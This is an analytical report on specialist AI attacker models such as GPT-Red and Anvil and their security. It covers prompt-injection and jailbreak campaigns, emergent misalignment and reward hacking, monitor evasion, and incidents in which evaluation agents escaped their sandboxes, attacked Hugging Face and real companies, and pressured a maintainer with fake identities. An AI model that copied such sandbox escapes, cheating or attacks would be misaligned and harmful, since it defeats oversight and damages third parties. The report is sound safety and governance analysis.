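The operations in Anthropic's threat report also relied mostly on ordinary methods. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen access keys, so the keys' owners paid for it and the activity was hidden among their normal use. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. Several groups used hacking software that anyone can download. Anthropic writes that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique.

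When Claude objected, some users changed the request or accepted less. A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version with anonymous sources. Claude also objected to a political bias in the operation's system for scoring staff, and the operator kept the bias under a neutral label.

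Criminals also attack AI systems directly. One Russian-speaking actor used prompt injection against an AI company, planting instructions in its automated testing system that caused the system to reveal access keys for several providers' models. The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using the same method with small changes for each. The actor was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

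Cases like these come from the people Anthropic caught, and the company chose the most notable ones. Someone with a very good attacker model might never appear in such a report. Anthropic also reports no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). Perhaps weaker models were good enough for these criminals, or perhaps the stronger models' safeguards kept them out. If the safeguards kept them out, a stolen attacker model would help misusers most with Fable and Mythos.

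Criminals who can get a capable model also won't necessarily do great damage with it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered the evidence of serious harm thin. By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But a month is a short time, and investigators may struggle to identify a model that runs on a criminal's own computer, where no company can monitor it.

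### Do misusers need an attacker model?

Some invented numbers show when they would. Suppose a criminal could do 100 units of damage with the best closed model and 80 with the best open one. Jailbreaking the closed model by hand works 30% of the time, and an attacker model would raise this to 90%. The open model is the best alternative, so the uplift is small:

0.90 × 100 − 80 = 10

Now suppose a new closed model has an ability that open models lack, so that the open one allows only 20 units of damage. The best alternative is then to jailbreak the closed model by hand, for an expected 30 units:

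0.90 × 100 − 0.30 × 100 = 60

The same attacker model adds six times as much in the second case as in the first. It is most dangerous in the months after a closed model gains a harmful ability, and becomes less dangerous as open models catch up. The first case seems closer to the truth for most of the crimes that Anthropic describes, while the second fits a government or terrorist group that wants an ability only the newest models have.

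Prompt injection is different because the attacker can't switch to an easier target. Someone who wants the files a particular company's assistant can read has to defeat that assistant. An open-weights model can help write the attack but can't replace the target. This makes GPT-Red, which was trained on a wide range of prompt injections, more dangerous in an attacker's hands than a comparison of open and closed models would suggest.

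### Would something simpler serve defenders as well?

Developers can also use human testers, who are still worth paying because they found strategies that Anvil missed. But if the forecast is even roughly right, human testers will fall further behind as targets improve.

Fixed test sets are cheap and quick to run, but they are poor at finding new weaknesses. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the two models had become almost immune to fixed ways of disguising a request. A developer that tested only with fixed disguises would get an excellent score and miss the adaptive attacks that cause most of the remaining failures.

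Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, point out that fixed tests miss rare failures, while methods that optimise individual prompts tend to find text no real user would write. They instead search for categories of everyday request that lead a model to violate its character specification, a description of how it should behave. This is a sensible way to find failures that ordinary users run into by accident, but it is less suited to deliberate attacks, because someone trying to misuse a model will write strange prompts if they work.

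The strongest alternative to a specialist is a general model with a good prompt. The developer has an advantage over nearly everyone else because it can switch off the safeguards on its own newest model and use that model as the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues' formula suggests that an attacker as capable as its target would get it to comply with about 31% of harmful requests within 25 tries. That would give the developer plenty to fix, and it could allow many more tries.

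Anvil is close to using a general model instead of a specialist, because its skill comes mainly from Claude. But its large lead over Anthropic's previous attack system suggests that the software around a model matters too. A developer that only typed a prompt into its newest model would probably miss many flaws that a proper attack system would find. Still, a developer could get very strong results without training a specialist.

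Training a specialist makes more sense when a developer needs a huge number of attacks, as OpenAI does for adversarial training. GPT-Red used less text than the prompted GPT-5.5, and a small saving on each attack adds up over a long training run. For a final test before release, the developer needs far fewer attacks and can put more resources into each.

A fair comparison would test one general model with a prompt alone, inside an attack system, and inside the same system after special training. Each version would get the same computing budget and the same finished target, and experts would count the distinct, serious flaws each found. If the trained version found only slightly more, the developer could do without it and would have one less set of dangerous weights to protect.

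## Does skill at attacking spread to other targets and conduct?

A developer that trains a specialist attacker needs to know how far its skill will spread. People often conflate three claims about this: that an attack found on one model works on another, that a model trained to attack for some goals can attack for new ones, and that training a model to attack changes how it behaves in general. We can infer little about the others from evidence for one. For example, an attack could work on every model even if the attacker that wrote it behaved well otherwise.

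### Attacks that work on other models

Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks developed on some models can work on others. They used open-weights models to find strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. At least one string worked for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled them.

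Those models are long out of date, but transfer is still uneven. Early GPT-Red attacks often failed against unfamiliar defenders. Strategies probably carry over better than exact wordings. For example, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies reused one method with only small changes.

Attacks that rarely transfer to other models can still matter when someone has many of them. If 100 attacks each had an independent 5% chance of working on another model, the chance that at least one worked would be 99%. Similar attacks tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower.

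An attacker model depends less on transfer because it can revise an attack that fails. It may still do better against the kind of model it was trained against. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against several targets and found that, for goals used in training, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Google's Gemma than to Qwen3-8B. The pattern disappeared for new goals. GPT-Red was trained against many defenders and broke nearly every model it faced, so a developer can't assume that its model is safe from an attacker just because the attacker wasn't trained against it.

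### Attacks for new goals

In April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that would work for any goal described in plain language. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and kept some out of training. The held-out goals mostly involved kinds of harm that ordinary safety datasets rarely cover.

For each goal, a large model first writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking rubric. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. The attacker, a much smaller model called Qwen3-8B, writes an attack for each prompt, and a judge uses the rubric to mark the target's answer. The attacker scores 1 for a success, 0 for a properly formatted attack that fails, and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack.

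On the goals used in training, 85% of the trained attacker's attempts succeeded on average, compared with 34% for the same model without training. On new goals, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%:

Gain on goals used in training: 85 − 34 = 51 points

Gain on new goals: 29 − 21 = 8 points

The attacker's skill did spread to new goals, but it improved mostly on the goals it had practised. Before training, its success rate on new goals was already about seven-tenths of what it was afterwards. Another attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 38% on new goals, but it didn't do best in the checks Padmakumar and colleagues used to choose a model, so the first attacker's 29% is the fairer result.

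The two gains were also measured differently. A model graded the attacks on familiar goals, while simple programs checked for signs of success on the new ones. Those programs can miss a real success or count a refusal as one. Some new goals scored zero with both the trained and the untrained attacker because the large model had rewritten the goal so much that the attacker was pursuing something else. The true gain could therefore be larger or smaller.

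Three passes through the training prompts gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker had begun to specialise. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved results on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. Padmakumar and colleagues trained only one attacker model, so a larger one might generalise much better. GPT-Red did well on scenarios and goals it hadn't trained on, and it succeeded against a live vending machine.

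A developer therefore can't make an attacker harmless by training it only on mild goals. Qwen3-8B had gone through ordinary safety training and still became an effective attacker, and anyone who got hold of the trained model could give it a new goal in one sentence. But because the gain on new goals was modest, a developer also can't train an attacker once and trust it to find every kind of flaw.

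### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect that Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The trained model then gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI enslave people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none.

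Two of their comparisons are especially relevant to attacker models. In one, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That training didn't cause the wider misbehaviour. In the other, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It became more willing to help with harm but showed much less hostility elsewhere. So harmful content alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. It also matters whether the model is deceiving the person it is meant to help.

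In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. It appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers also found it after reinforcement learning, the method used to train GPT-Red. They could largely reverse it with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

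Nobody appears to have published a test of emergent misalignment in an attacker model. Padmakumar and colleagues measured how often their attacks succeeded and how varied they were, but those results can't show how the attacker behaves on other tasks. Attack training could cause emergent misalignment because the attacker learns to write deceptive text meant to cause harm, much like an assistant that gives bad medical advice. But it may not, because the developer has asked for the attacks, so the attacker isn't deceiving the person it works for.

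Describing the work as authorised testing, which it is, will therefore probably help. The security class comparison supports this, as does an experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). After a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it began to misbehave more widely, including sabotaging safety research. When the prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated nearly all the time. The experiment didn't involve attacks on other models' safeguards, so a developer would still have to check whether the result applies there.

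### Cheating as a path to worse behaviour

An attacker could also learn bad conduct from how it is scored. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get around monitoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

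This is a concern with attacker models because a model rewarded for fooling its judge is training on the kind of task Anthropic used in the experiment. False successes could then teach the attacker that anything is permitted if it raises the score.

Careful design may reduce the problem. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they used detailed prompts and a separate rubric for each goal, but found more in early experiments that trained on a single goal and used a simple program as the judge. This informal comparison suggests that training on varied goals may help preserve the attacker's good conduct as well as its usefulness.

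### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when testing what a model can do. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access, but agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

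Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

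Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could cheat. The agents already knew how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject such answers. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did this, so they could have submitted the answers and got full marks. Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

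OpenAI puts the incident down to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they also were to join the message board. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and the model had sometimes earned a reward for them.

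The outside findings warrant some caution. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read most of the material. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation rests on the company's own review.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The prompts told them they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to it by mistake.

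| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and carried on |
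| Internal research model | Broke into a real company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hadn't studied this in depth when it published its assessment |

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models appeared to believe that everything was a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

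The change of mind is based on experiments with Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies labelled 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. Adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped using its original route only after an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

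Reminders about the limits of the task also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and it gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. The models were trying too hard to do what they had been told. That is less sinister than a model pursuing its own plans, but it was just as bad for the companies they attacked.

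### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI found similar behaviour in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to institute figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it.

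Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or a better ability to recognise tests. The second explanation would not be very reassuring, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could behave worse in real use.

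### What the companies changed

Both companies strengthened the containment around their tests. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for its riskiest work and monitors models' reasoning during training and testing. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It is also giving models more training against unsafe behaviour.

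Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Keep tests off the internet by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
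- Watch the model's reasoning and actions as they happen, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

The rule about instructions is a small change but probably a good one. A false claim about the environment gives a model a reason to treat real systems as pretend, and Mythos 5 repeatedly relied on that reason. So a developer that tells an attacker model its work is authorised should also tell it exactly what the authorisation covers.

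Monitoring helps only if it works and people act on it. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But a security tool had already flagged the same kind of activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. At Anthropic, one new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

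### Would an attacker model do the same?

The models in these incidents were hacking software, not attacking another AI's safeguards, but both jobs reward a model for continuing to try to get past a barrier meant to stop it. Anthropic writes that hacking tests favour "persistence and creativity" in getting around obstacles. A developer would want the same qualities in Anvil or GPT-Red.

Impossible tasks may be an even bigger problem for attacker models. The writer of a hacking exercise can check that it has a solution, but a safeguard test is run to find out whether there is a way through. As safeguards improve, a larger share of the attacker's tasks will be practically impossible, and OpenAI's agents turned to cheating under those conditions. A developer could reduce the pressure to cheat by limiting how long the attacker works on each task and by giving it an acceptable way to report that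 it found nothing.

But an attacker model usually needs far less freedom than the hacking agents, which could run code on computers connected to other systems. An attacker that looks for jailbreaks only has to send text to a target and read the reply, so a developer can limit it to that channel and keep the judge on a separate machine. Even an attacker that pursues a high score aggressively will have trouble breaking into a company if it can only send messages to an isolated copy of a chatbot.

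This protection is weaker when the target is an agent, because a successful attack may make the target act in the real world. The developer then has to isolate the target as carefully as it isolates the attacker.

The incidents also aren't evidence that attack training causes bad conduct, because all the models involved were general-purpose and Anthropic's still had their safety training. Ordinary training on tasks that models could cheat on may have been enough to cause the conduct. So a developer that doesn't build an attacker still faces the danger, since any capable and persistent agent may pose it.

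The analogy is therefore convincing about persistence but much less so about the damage an attacker could do. A developer could measure how much misbehaviour attack training adds by making three copies of one model. It would train one to attack under a prompt that describes the authorised test and its limits, another to attack without that prompt, and the third on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. It could then ask all three the questions that Betley and colleagues used, and give each an impossible task in a sealed environment with a forbidden shortcut. If only the attacker trained without the prompt misbehaved more than the copy trained on harmless tasks, describing the job truthfully during training would be an easy and effective precaution. If both attackers did, the developer would have reason to keep any trained attacker away from other work.

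## What could leak, and how is it protected?

Even if a developer stops an attacker model from reaching the outside world on its own, a thief or dishonest employee can still take it. Four things can leak: the model's weights, the attacks and transcripts it has produced, the method for training it, and access to a running copy.

| What leaks | Who could use it | How long it stays useful | Can the developer recall it? |
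|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with enough chips and the skill to run a large model | Until targets learn to resist it, or longer if the thief keeps training it | No |
| Stored attacks and transcripts | Almost anyone who can copy text | Often weeks or months for an attack, but indefinitely for a dangerous answer | No, but it can fix the flaws |
| Training method | Groups that can train models | Probably years | No |
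| Access to a running copy | Whoever has the key or password | Until the developer notices | Yes, but not the attacks the user has already saved |

Stored attacks take the least skill to use. The transcripts may be more dangerous than the attacks, because they also contain the target's replies. If an attack gets past a biological weapons classifier, the transcript may contain the information the classifier was meant to block. Fixing the classifier makes the attack useless, but the reply is still as dangerous as before. Developers should store the replies separately from the attacks, or delete them once experts have graded them.

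A thief with a large archive of an attacker model's transcripts might also be able to train a rough copy of the model without getting its weights. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the thief collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them meaningfully improves another model at high-risk tasks. An attacker model can easily produce that many transcripts, since Tava's small attacker wrote more than 110,000 attacks in three training runs.

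Training methods are hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways they could leak. Unlike weights, a method is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation. Much of the method for training attacker models is already public. Paulus and colleagues published AdvGame, which works on small open-weights models, and describe the attacker it produces as a general-purpose red-teaming agent that can probe any model. OpenAI's remaining secrets are probably the details of GPT-Red's scenarios and rewards. Leaking them would mostly help a rival company or a government, because few others have the computing power to use them.

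Anvil doesn't fit neatly into the table, because someone who stole only its software would still need a capable model that will carry out attacks, perhaps an open-weights model with its refusals removed.

### How quickly a leak loses its value

An illustrative example shows why weights are worse to lose than a list of attacks. Suppose a list of 100 working attacks leaks, and half of those that still work stop working every two weeks as companies fix flaws and replace models. After *t* weeks, the number still working is:

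100 × 0.5^(*t*/2)

This gives 25 after four weeks and about 6 after eight. After 14 weeks it gives 100 × 0.5^7 ≈ 0.8, or about one.

Now suppose the weights leak instead, and the thief uses them to find 10 new working attacks each week. These go out of date at the same rate, which means that about 29% stop working each week. The thief's collection grows until the weekly losses equal the 10 additions:

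10 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 34

The thief would then have about 34 working attacks after each week's additions, for as long as the attacker could keep finding new ones.

That period ends when developers train their models against the attacker. A stolen copy of GPT-Red would be much less useful against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on its attacks, than against earlier models. But the thief could turn to other companies' models, which may not have had the same training. The thief could also train the stolen attacker further against newer targets, which isn't possible with a list.

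The two-week figure is invented, and how long real attacks keep working varies a lot. The hacking tool that Trim was selling in June 2026 used jailbreaks he had posted nearly 12 weeks earlier. But Anthropic's improved classifier missed only 0.4% of the old attacks on Claude's hidden reasoning, so one repair can make most of a list useless at once. Attacks on open-weights models may never stop working, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

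### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company of one of the report's authors, explains that they identified 38 distinct ways to attack. They then estimated which of these were feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to governments. Each security level describes the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

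| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 wasn't yet possible and would require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out a first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly reach it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to get there. He also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. This may be the most important change since 2024, because a criminal group with a very good hacking model could be as dangerous as an attacker one level higher, and a company's security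 level could then fall even if its defences stayed the same.

In 2026 RAND adapted the scale to training methods, again with five levels. An archive of attacks has to be considered separately, because some of the best protections for weights rely on the weights being large. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves its network. At 10 megabytes per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than two days, which gives the company time to notice. A hundred attacks could fit in one megabyte, which would take a tenth of a second to copy.

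### What developers say they do

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is for internal use only. Keeping it separate from the models that customers use does little to stop an employee from copying its weights or a hacker from breaking into the system that stores them. The announcement doesn't explain who may use GPT-Red, how OpenAI stores its attacks, or whether anyone reviews what staff do with it.

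Anthropic has also published security information about its models in general, though not about Anvil specifically. In February 2026, it listed ten controls for protecting model weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, and only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company also limits the speed of outgoing data and collects security logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual activity.

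Anthropic says it began a company-wide security effort in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. These measures should also help protect an attacker model if it runs on the same systems. But Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. An attacker model is used mostly in evaluations, so a developer can't assume that controls on its main systems will protect the model.

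Anthropic designed ASL-3, the stronger set of protections in its framework, to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. It explicitly doesn't cover attacks by state programmes that target the company or by about ten other groups with similar resources. It also doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

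On RAND's scale, this protection seems close to level 3 against outsiders but lower against insiders. That gap is serious for an attacker model because the people who run it are best placed to steal it. Red-teamers also have a good reason to possess working attacks, so a dishonest one could copy the attacks without attracting much attention. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

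Logging helps only if someone or something reads the logs. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's monitors checked all the reasoning from the most common agent software in its internal AI traffic, but only 0.2% of a large class of other requests involving tools and 0.02% of everything else. If an employee misused a model for 1,000 requests in the 0.2% class, the monitors would check roughly two of them. In August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

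One incident shows why the gaps matter. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. If someone copied a file of attacks, there would be much less to notice.

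Anthropic plans to improve its protections by logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. The blogger thezvi, who describes this plan in a detailed review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the company is some way from achieving it.

### Has anyone checked?

Most of what the public knows about these protections comes from the companies themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's outside opinion. They describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on the report's text, so they could judge whether Anthropic's arguments made sense but not whether its controls worked. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic made no redactions, and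 METR didn't change its conclusions.

In an earlier exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is better evidence of how well the protections work than any list of controls, but the exercise did not test whether the weights could be stolen.

The public account of weight security is also incomplete. In August, Anthropic published caveats to six of its ten controls only in redacted form and didn't say which six. The secrecy may be sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it makes outside inspection more important. In a follow-up letter about the summer's hacking-test incidents, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered a question about which internal systems a compromised model could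 reach.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly described how it secures its attacker model, so an inspector has no specific commitment to check. The inspector could start by asking who used the model last month and comparing the answer with the access logs.

### The contractor exemption

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a failure in one of its most important safeguards, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

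The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nobody could discover the problem from the usual reports, which were empty.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had checked these workers. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated weapon-makers it worries about. It says such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

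Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Deliberate red teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest:

1,197 − 757 − 62 = 378

Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62. It also thinks someone would need weeks of repeated help to make real progress towards a biological weapon. Both points are fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers, because a malicious red-teamer would ask the same questions as an honest one and would be hidden among the 378.

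The lapse is relevant to attacker models because they usually need such exemptions. Anvil could hardly run with Claude's safeguards on, so turning them off for this work is reasonable. But the contractor exemption spread far beyond the people it was for, lasted eleven months, and also turned off logging, which removed the evidence of its effects. A developer could avoid this with little effort by giving each exemption a named owner and an end date, and by ensuring that the same setting can't turn off logging. thezvi reports that Anthropic's main worry is that similar gaps exist elsewhere, which seems right given how long this one lasted.

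### Known cases of unauthorised access

People outside Anthropic have also gained access to one of its restricted models. In April 2026, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies to help them strengthen their security. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a small group in a private online chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

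Anthropic's August report probably describes the same case. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that worked for several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights. But the model had been within reach for about two weeks. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Anvil never needed more than three and a half hours for its first success against a target. At that pace, two weeks with a similar attacker would be enough to break 96 targets one after another:

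14 × 24 ÷ 3.5 = 96

The company can recall access quickly once it knows, so the damage depends mostly on how long it takes to find out.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. An attacker model that only a small internal team can use should be easier to protect. But both this case and the classifier lapse involved contractors, so a developer needs to include vendors' staff when it counts the people with access.

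There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of a stolen attacker model. This is only weak evidence that attacker models are secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced GPT-Red and Anvil only in the second half of 2026, and a company may not notice a theft. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies was looking for an unreleased Claude model and didn't reach it. The people who gained access to Mythos Preview came close to having an attacker model. thezvi notes that the key allowed unrestricted conversations, and a capable model without restrictions needs only instructions to become a simple attacker.

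### Would a stolen frontier model be worse?

An attacker model is arguably the worst thing for a company to lose, because a thief might use it to jailbreak models from several companies and get the knowledge or skills that their safeguards keep out of reach. The companies would have to find and repair the flaws while the thief was already using them.

But a thief who uses a jailbreak still depends on the company that runs the target. The company can see the requests, close the account and change its classifiers. A thief who steals a frontier model without safeguards can use its dangerous abilities on computers that nobody else monitors. If the stolen model still refuses harmful requests, the thief can probably train the refusals out cheaply, as people can with open-weights models. The thief can then use the model as an attacker, as Anthropic does with Claude in Anvil.

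For most kinds of serious harm, losing the frontier model therefore seems worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as companies make it harder to get the same abilities in other ways, such as training another model on its answers. Better safeguards on a public model are thus a reason to protect its weights more strongly.

Prompt injection is the main exception, because the thief can't switch to an easier target and a specialist like GPT-Red may be better at it than a more capable general model. A small attack model could also pose a greater risk than its general ability suggests if the developer treats it as a research tool and keeps it on less secure systems.

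GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and probably still has most of that model's general abilities, so someone who stole its weights would get both a capable general model and a specialist attacker. OpenAI should therefore protect GPT-Red at least as well as it protects GPT-5.5, even though no customer uses it.

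## Who should be allowed to use an attacker model?

Besides securing an attacker model against unauthorized use, its developer has to decide who may use it. The developer can restrict it to its own staff, share it with government testers, offer it to outsiders it has vetted, publish the training method without the weights, or release the weights to everyone.

### The range of choices

The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself so that people who hijack AI agents can't use it. Since OpenAI has publicly described the training, the restriction works only if others can't easily train a similar model. Chris Choquette-Choo, an OpenAI researcher, says that training a "super-attacker" from the idea isn't trivial.

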